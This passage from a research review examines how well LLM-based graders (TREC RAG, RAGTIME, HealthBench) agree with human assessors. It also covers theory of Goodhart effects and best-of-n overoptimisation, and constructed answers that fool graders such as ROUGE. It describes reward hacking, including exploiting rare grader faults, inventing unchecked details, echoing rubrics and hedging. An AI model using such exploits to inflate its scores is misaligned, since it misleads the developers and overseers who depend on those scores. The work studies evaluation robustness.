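GPT-4o also graded more strictly than the assessors. On the edited nuggets, it found full support in 27.2 per cent of cases and partial support in 18.7 per cent, compared with 35.6 and 6.6 per cent for the assessors. The strict score counts partial support as a miss, so GPT-4o's strict scores were lower. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same clear verdict, either full support or none, in about 71 per cent of cases. It is hard to say how good that is, because nobody measured how often two assessors would agree on the same matches.

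### The 2025 results

TREC's 2025 RAG track replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences, such as one about athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side of sport. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives each run's scores for 22 requests. For 20 of the runs, assessors edited the nuggets and matched them by hand.

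When the 20 runs are ranked by their published strict vital scores, the fully manual and fully automatic rankings agree with a tau of about 0.82. Tau was about 0.84 when GPT-4.1 matched the assessors' own nuggets, and about 0.78 with machine-made nuggets drawn from passages that the assessors had judged relevant. These values differ by only a few pairs of runs, so they are weak evidence about which kind of automation lowers agreement most. Still, the 2024 result held up reasonably well on harder requests and newer systems.

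GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors, but the following year GPT-4.1 was more lenient. Using identical nuggets, the assessors gave the 20 runs an average of 0.25 and GPT-4.1 gave them 0.34, scoring every run higher. The cause is unclear because the grading model, the requests and the answers had all changed. A correction for strictness based on the first year would have moved the next year's scores further from the assessors'.

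The track also had a task in which teams submitted automatic judgements of how relevant a passage was to a request, on a scale from 0 to 4. The best of these agreed with the assessors on only 30 to 34 per cent of passages. The top entry, which used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, reached 34 per cent with a kappa of 0.21. Another entry agreed on 32 per cent but had a kappa of 0.00, so its agreement was no better than chance.

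These figures are for passages rather than answers, and exact agreement on a five-point scale is a demanding test because a 3 in place of a 4 counts as a complete miss. They still matter for answers because AutoNuggetizer builds its list from passages that an automatic judge has accepted. Although agreement on single passages was weak, the automatic labels ranked systems much as the assessors' labels did. Upadhyay and colleagues scored 46 retrieval runs with the assessors' labels and again with labels from a group of language models. The two rankings have a tau of about 0.92 on the track's first listed measure, which gives the most weight to passages near the top of each list.

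### Cited reports at RAGTIME

In RAGTIME, another 2025 TREC track, systems had to write reports based on news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, with a citation for each claim. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) compares human grading with Auto-ARGUE, which uses a language model, here Llama 3 70B, to check nuggets and citations. Assessors wrote the nuggets as questions with acceptable answers, about 16 for each report request. Auto-ARGUE used these same nuggets, so it automated only the matching of reports to nuggets and the citation checks.

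Agreement was lower than in the RAG track. Across runs, tau was 0.55 for nugget coverage, 0.66 for the share of sentences supported by their citations, and 0.62 for F1, which combines the two. Lawrie and colleagues also used a version of tau that gives less weight to swaps between runs with similar scores. It was lower still, at 0.42 for nugget coverage and 0.50 for F1, so the disagreements were not mostly between runs with similar scores.

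Auto-ARGUE also scored runs far higher than the assessors did. It gave its top run for nugget coverage 0.50, but the assessors gave that run 0.18 and no run more than 0.24. Citations probably explain some of the gap, because a nugget counted as covered only if the sentence containing it had proper support, and the assessors accepted far fewer citations than Auto-ARGUE did.

The human scores are themselves partly model-generated. Because of an error in assigning the work, assessors completed only 17,071 of the 25,032 citation judgements, and the organisers used GPT-5 Mini for the other 7,961. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81.

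Lawrie and colleagues tested how much the missing judgements mattered by counting them all as supported, and then all as unsupported. For nugget coverage, counting them as supported produced a ranking that had a tau of 0.82 with the published one, and counting them as unsupported left the ranking almost unchanged. For sentence support, counting them as supported lowered tau to 0.48. The "human" ranking on sentence support therefore depends heavily on how missing judgements are counted, which makes Auto-ARGUE's tau of 0.66 with it hard to interpret. Auto-ARGUE's figure for nugget coverage is more reliable.

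### Generating the nuggets automatically

Auto-ARGUE still needed nuggets written by people. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to generate them automatically for the same RAGTIME runs. Their program summarises each relevant article, has a language model write at most six question-and-answer pairs about it, and merges questions that mean the same thing. For example, "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" become one nugget that accepts either 305 feet or 93 metres. A classifier trained on 19 quality criteria then picks the best 20 nuggets for each request.

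Across 59 runs and 16 requests, the rankings from generated and manual nuggets had a tau of 0.734. The paper says at one point that the manual nuggets were matched by hand, but for this comparison Auto-ARGUE matched both sets. The result therefore shows that the two sets are fairly interchangeable when the same language model applies them. Any mistake that Auto-ARGUE makes with both sets raises the agreement.

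Li and colleagues also compared their fully automatic ranking with the fully manual one. Tau fell to 0.505, which means that the two rankings ordered about a quarter of all pairs differently. With manual nuggets and automatic matching, tau was still only 0.578, so most of the disagreement came from the matching rather than the generated nuggets. On NeuCLIR, an earlier TREC track with similar reports, tau was 0.586 for the fully automatic ranking and 0.630 with manual nuggets and automatic matching. For these multilingual reports, better matching would therefore improve agreement more than better nugget lists.

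Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the nuggets. The tau of 0.734 came from nuggets written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With nuggets from Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.319, although Li and colleagues found those nuggets well formed and factually sound. They suspect circularity, because ten of the runs came from a system that also used Llama to write reports around nuggets, and those runs received inflated scores.

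### Rubric graders against experts

The best-known validation of a rubric grader comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria weighted from −10 to 10, and GPT-4.1 is used to grade whether an answer meets each criterion. To check those grades, OpenAI had physicians judge a large sample of answers on 34 criteria that many conversations share, such as whether an answer refers the user to emergency care clearly enough.

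HealthBench measured how well GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades using macro F1, which averages the grader's F1 for "met" and for "not met", so that a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71. HealthBench also scored each physician against the other physicians in the same way, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven conversation themes.

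That is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can replace a typical physician in applying these 34 criteria, but weaker evidence for the HealthBench score as a whole. Most of the rubrics' more than 48,000 different criteria were written for a single conversation, and the comparison did not cover those. It also tested only individual verdicts. A physician could accept every verdict and still prefer the lower-scoring of two answers, because the total depends on which criteria the rubric includes and how it weights them. This matters more now that developers also use rubric scores as training rewards.

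HealthBench takes for granted that splitting a judgement into many small verdicts is a good idea. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested that assumption. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a language model to give marks on a fixed scale:

- Single rubric: the model gets the whole rubric and returns a mark in one step.
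- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed.
- List of items: the model checks one required element at a time, and the marks are added up, much as in nugget scoring.
- Criteria decomposition: a language model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for the instructions that give the smallest error on artificial examples.

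They tried these on four sets of material that experts had already marked.

| Set | Material | Expert marks |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 school essays | 1 to 6, from two or three graders |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers to advanced biology questions | task-specific scales, average of three biologists |
| TwistDNA | records of AI agents trying to order DNA | 0 to 6, from one biologist |
| HarmBench | 596 replies to harmful requests | 0 to 3, sum of three yes-or-no marks |

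The single rubric did best overall. Its average error, adjusted for the different scales, was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of simpler or specially trained grading models. Splitting the rubric into sub-criteria consistently gave worse results. Checking items one by one had no consistent advantage, though it may help with smaller models or long lists. Rewriting and optimising the prompt often made the marks noisier or fitted them too closely to the artificial examples.

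These results show that a more elaborate grader is not necessarily more accurate, and that its designers should compare it with a single plain prompt. They don't contradict the case for nuggets, because an answer to a history question is easier to break into facts than an essay's persuasiveness.

The models beaten in the study were modest: two open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family. Dev and colleagues also found that the best grader matched or beat people without specialist training, but only three such people marked the essays and three the biology answers, in what they call a preliminary pilot. They left out reasoning models because of their cost and because their marks vary between attempts.

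Average error also measures something different from the correlations in the TREC studies. If most answers in a set deserve a 3 or a 4, a grader that gives every answer 3.5 will have a small error but cannot tell good answers from bad. Mistral 7B wrote all 48 answers in BioTAQ, so that set cannot show whether a grader would rank different systems correctly. A low error on these sets suggests that the marks are about right on average, but developers who want to compare systems need a separate test.

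### The top of the ranking

High agreement over a whole set of systems may not carry over to the best ones. In Clarke and Dietz's re-analysis of passage judgements from TREC 2024, tau fell only from 0.89 over all 75 systems to about 0.85 among the best 60, but it was 0.51 among the best 20. The grader and the assessors ordered about 150 of the 2,775 pairs of systems differently. About 47 of those pairs were within the top 20, where 7 per cent of all pairs produced roughly 30 per cent of the disagreements.

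This finding is about retrieved passages, judged by hand for only 27 queries, so it doesn't directly show that graders of long answers have the same problem. The run scores from the 2025 tracks are a further check, and two of the comparisons involve written answers.

| Evaluation | Graded material | Tau, all systems | Tau, strongest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2024 RAG | passages | 0.89 (75 systems) | 0.51 (top 20) |
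| TREC 2025 RAG | passages | 0.92 (46 systems) | 0.51 (top 10) |
| TREC 2025 RAG | answers, strict vital score | 0.82 (20 systems) | 0.66 (top 10) |
| RAGTIME 2025 | reports, F1 | 0.62 (all runs) | 0.14 (top 10) |

The 2025 values are derived from the scores in the overviews by Upadhyay and colleagues and by Lawrie and colleagues, except for the 0.62, which Lawrie and colleagues report directly. "Strongest" means strongest according to the human assessors. Agreement drops in every row, for both answers and passages, but the size of the drop depends on the cutoff for "strongest". For the 2025 passages, tau among the top 20 is still about 0.81.

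Some of the drop probably comes from noise in the human rankings. In RAGTIME, the human F1 scores of the ten best runs range only from 0.117 to 0.145. Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from the grader would require a second ranking of the same top systems by independent assessors.

Li and colleagues report a seemingly contrary result from an analysis of only the run that each RAGTIME team had ranked as its highest priority. On these 12 runs, the tau between generated and manual nuggets was 0.748, slightly higher than on all 59. But a weak team's highest-priority run may still be poor, so the 12 runs probably vary widely in quality, which makes them easier to order than the 12 best runs would be.

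Li and colleagues chose this subset because a user comparing promising systems doesn't know in advance which ones assessors would rank highest. That fairly describes many practical situations, but it applies less well to a developer who already has a strong system and wants to know whether a small change has improved it.

### The organisers' case

The organisers of the TREC RAG track have good reasons to use automatic judging despite these limits. In their study of the 2024 passage judgements, they concluded that automatic judgements could replace manual ones for ranking whole runs, and that having people correct or filter a model's output brought no clear gain in agreement. They also want to learn which kinds of system work, so a grader that reliably separates strong methods from weak ones is useful to them even if it can't identify the best system.

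Human grading is slow and expensive. Writing nuggets by hand took about two and a half hours per question, so the 301 questions of the 2024 track would have needed some 750 hours before anyone began matching answers to nuggets. The assessors could cover only 56 questions and two runs per team, whereas AutoNuggetizer graded every run on all 301. At RAGTIME, the organisers used automatic grading alone for reports of up to 10,000 characters because human assessment would have been too expensive.

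The extra questions can also make a ranking more accurate if the grader's mistakes are mostly random, so 301 automatically graded questions could rank two close systems better than 20 graded by hand. Neither track tested whether this holds for its strongest runs.

Pradeep and colleagues describe AutoNuggetizer as potentially a good surrogate at the level of whole runs but warn against relying on it for single questions. They also hope that developers can now use it to "climb hills quickly and in a meaningful way", that is, to improve a system step by step using its score. This requires the grader to judge small differences between successive versions of one system, where the evidence for agreement is weakest. The tau of 0.887 also comes from 2024 runs that teams submitted before the organisers had published any AutoNuggetizer results, so few of those systems can have been tuned to raise its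 score.

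## Theory and simulation: how a grader that agrees with people can fail once optimised

Theory and simulation can show how a grader that agrees with human assessors may stop doing so once models are optimised against it. Differences in the pattern of the grader's errors can determine whether optimisation makes the answers better or worse, even when those differences barely affect its correlation with assessors.

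### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it, all of which can affect graded answers:

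- Regressional: a score contains both quality and error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors. If a grader misreads some answers at random, the top-scoring answer of 16 is probably one that it misread in the answer's favour.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary answers fails for extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the grader's training data, it may keep rewarding length beyond the point where length helps.
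- Causal: someone changes a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Well-informed answers tend to use technical terms, but telling a system to use more of them doesn't make it better informed.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the grader. A team that wants to top a leaderboard could add sentences that echo the rubric and tell the reader nothing.

The first two mechanisms require only selection, so they can affect best-of-n. Causal failures require a change in how the model produces answers, such as a new prompt or further training. The mechanisms often occur together.

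### Normal, independent error

Regressional failure is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

The error is normally distributed and independent of quality. Within one system, answer quality has a standard deviation (SD) of 1 and the error has an SD of 2. Average quality varies across systems with an SD of 0.3. Assessors measure quality exactly.

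Within a system, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 = 5, so the answer-level correlation is 1/√5, or 0.45. Averaging over 100 questions divides the within-system variances by 100. Across systems, the assessors' averages then have a variance of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the grader's averages have a variance of 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. The system-level correlation is √(0.10/0.14), or about 0.85. A validation study that reported only the system-level correlation would make the grader look good despite its lower correlation on individual answers.

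Now suppose one system draws 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. For simplicity, assume that answers to the same question vary as much as answers to different questions. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 SDs above the mean. The score's SD is √5, or 2.24, so selection raises the average score by 3.95. Quality makes up a fifth of the score's variance, so it accounts for a fifth of the gain, or 0.79, and error accounts for the other 3.16.

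The gain of 0.79 is real and larger than most differences between the systems, so best-of-16 is worth doing even with this noisy grader. But the grader's scores no longer give a fair comparison with other systems, because a rival whose answers were truly 2 points better would score only 2 points higher on average and rank below the system that used selection.

Quality keeps rising in this model because an answer's expected quality is a straight-line function of its score. Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

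expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

In the example, each extra point of score adds 0.2 points of expected quality, however high the score is. With 1,000 draws, the average score rises by 7.25 and quality by 1.45. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to correct, because Bayesian statistics provides the method. Here, dividing the rise in score by five corrects the estimate of the improvement, but it doesn't change which answer is selected.

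### Errors that make quality stall or fall

Two changes to the example show how much the result depends on the grader's error. In the first, the error comes from length instead of chance. The grader adds 2 points for each SD an answer is above the average length and subtracts 2 for each SD below it. Suppose the average length is also the ideal one, and quality falls by 0.15 times the square of an answer's distance from it in SDs. This does little harm among ordinary answers, where the answer-level correlation is 0.44, almost the same as before.

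In the second case, the grader measures quality perfectly except for a rare fault. One answer in 1,000, regardless of quality, receives the maximum score, which is 5 SDs above the average. If several answers trigger the fault, the system picks one of them at random. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.99.

The table shows how much best-of-n improves average quality with each grader.

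| Answers drawn | Random normal error (correlation 0.45) | Length error (0.44) | Rare fault (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With the length error, quality peaks at around 25 draws and then declines, because the selected answers get longer and the harm grows with the square of the excess length. The scores rise exactly as they do with random error, so a developer who looks only at scores can't tell the two errors apart. The nearly perfect grader is by far the best for small n. But 1,000 draws have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one faulty score, and from 1,000 draws onwards this grader does worse than the one whose correlation is 0.45.

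*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in general terms. Best-of-n mostly returns answers from the very top of the score distribution, and at n = 64 nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1 per cent. Quality can decline as n grows only if, somewhere in the ranking, answers with higher scores are worse on average. A defect that affects only a small share of answers, at the top of the ranking, has little effect until n approaches one divided by that share, which is why the fault in the example matters at around 1,000 draws.

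They also analyse the case where quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. With normal error, quality keeps rising towards its limit, because each further point of error is less likely than the last, and a very high score is therefore more plausible if quality is high too. With Laplace error, the tails shrink at a constant exponential rate, so each further point of error is as unlikely as the last. Beyond some level, a higher score then gives no further information about quality, and the gain in quality levels off.

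With heavy-tailed error, very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The highest scores then come almost entirely from error, and average quality returns to that of a random choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an even worse case, in which score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items. This happens when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than quality has.

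The simulations by Gui and colleagues also show that a test with limited n can miss an eventual decline. They drew errors from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality fell within 512 draws. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls.

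Even without heavy-tailed errors, best-of-n can select worse answers than random selection would. This can happen when a grader's errors are normally distributed but larger for bad answers, because the highest scores then go to bad answers with large positive errors. In one of the simulations where quality fell, the grader still ordered 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ₁ and SD σ₁, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger SD σ₂. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

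n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the SDs are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7, but about 3,000 if the second SD is 1.25. A difference in spread that few agreement studies report can therefore change a grader's safe range by a factor of about 400.

### The 2022 simulation

Tracing such a decline with real assessors would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues simulated the assessors with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90 per cent of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored those answers.

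They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n they used the formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, log 16 is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so the distance is about 1.84 nats. The first term is log 16 because the answer with the highest possible score becomes 16 times as likely. The second is subtracted because most selected answers score somewhat lower than that. Even at n = 60,000, the distance is only about 10 nats.

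Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, not always the exact distance. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, which is normal for long answers. The formula also assumes that scores don't tie. Nugget scores that take only about ten values will often tie, so the true distance may be well below the formula's value.

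Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score's change from its starting value followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the loss that builds up with more optimisation. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 16 draws, the whole gain would be gone at about 4,200. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen from data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

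They suggest that α reflects regressional Goodhart and β mostly extremal Goodhart. The length example above fits this reading. Its gain grows in proportion to the strength of selection and its loss grows roughly with the square of that strength, so its curve has about the same shape as theirs.

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better, and α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies were barely better than guessing. When a larger model wrote the answers, optimisation improved them less because they started from a higher level, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

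The experiment used GPT-3 models, and no person judged the optimised answers. If the gold model and the proxies share a weakness, such as a preference for confident wording, answers that exploit it score higher on both, so the simulation probably understates this kind of failure. Its graders were also learned preference models without rubrics or answer keys. The study is good evidence that a decline can occur and follow a regular course, but its values of α and β don't carry over to a nugget or rubric grader.

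### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Its error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. The reference score was the trained model's win rate as judged by GPT-4, so it was also automatic. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

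Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted a rule for the effect of data, which the 2022 study had not described cleanly. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows roughly as

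√(min(log M, K))

According to this rule, optimising further than about log M brings no benefit, and extra data helps very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases √(log M) by only 41 per cent. The experiments used proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest gold score. The results fitted √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments did not test human preferences, and no model was trained on the proxy's scores.

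### Limits on distance

Developers often try to keep a model close to its original version during training by subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty cannot guarantee good results if the grader's error is heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from the original and without its answers getting better on average.

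For example, suppose a grader's error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³. Answers with errors above 100 points then occur one time in a million. If training makes them occur one time in 100 and keeps the relative frequencies of all other answers the same, the average score rises by about 1.5 points at a distance of only 0.08 nats from the original model. If training instead makes errors above 10,000 points occur one time in 10,000, the average rises by the same amount at a distance of only 0.002 nats. With normally distributed scores, raising the average by one standard deviation requires a distance of at least 0.5 nats.

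Best-of-n is safer in this respect because it can make an answer at most n times as likely, whereas the second case in the example made the extreme answers 100 million times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of rewards whose tails can be heavier than those of a normal distribution but are lighter than those of a power law. Best-of-n can also return only answers that the original model produces, so, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often that model produces it and on the number of draws. With 1,000 draws per question, an exploit that occurs once in a million answers turns up for about one question in 1,000. Reinforcement learning that finds the same exploit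 can train the model to use it routinely, so a grader that passes a best-of-n test may still fail in training.

The theorem shows that a harmful solution exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which they tested on up to 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Scores for the model-written sequences looked approximately normal. A search for high-scoring nonsense found only small gains, from texts that an ordinary language model would almost never write. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so their results don't rule out heavy tails.

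If the tails are light, something else must explain the fall in quality in the 2022 simulation. Kwa and colleagues think the cause was probably dependence between error and quality, and they show that a little dependence is enough. In their example, the grader's errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only on answers within one SD of average quality. Under strong selection, the highest scores all go to middling answers with errors in their favour, and the quality of the selected answers returns to the average. A grader can therefore be unbiased at every level of quality and still be useless for strong optimisation.

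### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have faced a similar problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. For graders, the treatment is a change to the system and the true outcome is the assessors' judgement, so the condition becomes:

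P(judgement | score, system) = P(judgement | score)

In other words, once the score is known, it should make no difference which system wrote the answer or how its developers tuned it. A correlation between score and quality does not guarantee this. In the normal-error model, each extra point in an ordinary system's average score predicts 0.71 points of average quality (0.10/0.14). The system that used best-of-16 scored 3.95 points above the rest on average, which would predict a quality gain of about 2.8, but its quality improved by only 0.79.

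In that model, the condition holds for single answers because best-of-n selects only on the score, so an answer with a given score has the same expected quality whether or not it is selected. People could therefore predict the result of best-of-n by judging enough high-scoring answers in advance. Training can break the relationship for single answers too, because it changes which kinds of answer get a given score.

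The most serious failure is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. The drug was approved on that basis, but later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

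The same can happen with answers. Suppose that, among answers from any one system, each extra point of score goes with 0.2 points of quality. Training raises the average score by 3 points, which suggests a gain of 0.6 in quality. But the model has also learned to invent supporting details, which the grader doesn't check. This lowers quality by 1 point at every score, so the net effect is a loss of 0.4. Score and quality are positively correlated both before and after training, so checking the correlation again would not reveal the loss.

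Prentice's conditions do not fully solve the problem. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that a surrogate can satisfy them without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, for instance when both have a common cause. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* also calls the main condition probably unrealistic because it is so strict. A later approach, summarised in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, requires that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. Plain nugget recall fails this test because adding false statements makes an answer worse without changing its recall.

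Developers evaluating a grader should study changes in scores as well as the scores themselves. They could take several prompt changes or training runs, measure how much each one altered the grader's score and the assessors' judgement, and check whether the two changes correlate.

### The shape of the error in real graders

Theory's predictions depend on facts it cannot supply, above all how often a real grader makes large errors and on what kinds of answer. Ordinary validation data contain little of this information. For example, of the 2,079 answers that people rated for Xian and colleagues, only about 21 are in the top 1 per cent of any grader's scores and two in the top 0.1 per cent. Researchers would need many more human judgements of top-scoring answers to tell whether a grader is suitable for best-of-1,000.

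Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question. They found few, all in code generation. This is reassuring for moderate values of n, but 32 answers per question cannot show what happens when n is 1,000, and the tasks had answers that a program could check.

In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model failed when it received the answers without the questions. The share of correct answers peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. When a masked question replaced the real one, the drop was no longer statistically significant. The failure therefore depended on the format of the input as well as on the missing information, and a small change to a grader's prompt could have a similar effect.

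Rubric and nugget scores normally have a fixed maximum, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Bad answers can still receive the maximum score, however, as in the table. The risk with bounded scores depends on how many answers score near the maximum and how good those answers are. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the concentration of answers near the maximum as a property of each prompt, so a grader may be safe for some questions and exploitable for others.

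Best-of-n experiments with ROUGE and training experiments with rubric graders measure some of these errors directly. For training, people have to judge the trained model's own answers, not just a sample of the original model's top-scoring answers, and do so again as training continues.

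## Constructed answers and probe systems: scores raised without training

A grader's most damaging errors may be too rare to show up in an ordinary sample of answers, so some researchers construct an answer, or a whole system, that should score well only if the grader has a particular flaw. A high score for an obviously bad answer, such as a reply to a different question, is enough to reveal the flaw. If the answer might be good, people have to judge it too, because a trick that raises the score can also improve the answer.

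Unlike a low correlation, a successful attack identifies something specific that the grader gets wrong, but it can't show how often a developer or a training run would find the same weakness. A failed attack is weaker evidence because someone else may find a better attack.

### Irrelevant and copied text

ROUGE was an early target. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested it on ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Instead of answering each question, they submitted either the question itself, copied five times, or a randomly chosen answer to another question. They compared the scores with those of two published systems, RAG and BART + DPR, and of their own system, which then topped the public leaderboard. They also scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers.

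| Text submitted as the answer | ROUGE-L (validation set) |
|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |

The copied question beat both published systems and came close to the human answer. On a separate test set it scored 16.9, still above RAG (14.1) but slightly below BART + DPR (17.4). For a question about shielding electronics from solar flares, an unrelated answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4, while a detailed human answer scored 18.6.

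Copying the question works because a good answer is likely to repeat some of the question's words, and five copies work better than one because longer texts tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores on this collection. The scoring rule also helps irrelevant text, even a random answer, because the program compares each answer with about 12 human answers to the same question and keeps only the best match.

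The comparison is a little unfair to the human answers. Reddit users can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them, so their answers to one question probably overlap less than if they had written them independently. But this does not justify ROUGE-L's ranking, which put the system three points ahead. When volunteers compared the longest human answer with the system's answer, they preferred the human one 68 per cent of the time and the system's 14 per cent, with ties making up the rest.

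In another test, Krishna and colleagues took each question, found the seven most similar questions in the training data, and submitted the longest answer to any of them. These copied answers scored 21.1, about the same as the human answers. Many of them may have been good, because at least 81 per cent of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data. Human judgement is needed here because the score alone does not show whether the answers were good.

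In one experiment, ROUGE correctly showed little difference between two versions of a system. When researchers replaced the documents the system had retrieved with random paragraphs from Wikipedia, ROUGE-L hardly changed, from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers also saw little difference, preferring the original version 40 per cent of the time and the altered one 33 per cent. The fault was in the system, which evidently made almost no use of the documents it retrieved.

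Similar attacks exist for summaries. In 2007 Jonas Sjöbergh described a program that picked words greedily using a statistical model of the source text. Its summaries scored high on ROUGE, but readers would not have considered them good. In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) generated broken sentences that outscored leading summarisation systems on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

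A developer who tunes on ROUGE could, without noticing, make answers longer and restate the question more often, even though nobody would release a system that repeats the question five times.

### Hedging against an answer key

A language model that compares an answer with a key should be harder to fool than a count of shared words. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested this with 3,565 questions from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They removed the options and used the correct one as the key. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then answered the questions in four ways:

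- Ordinary: a concise answer of three or four sentences.
- Verbose: an answer of 10 to 15 sentences.
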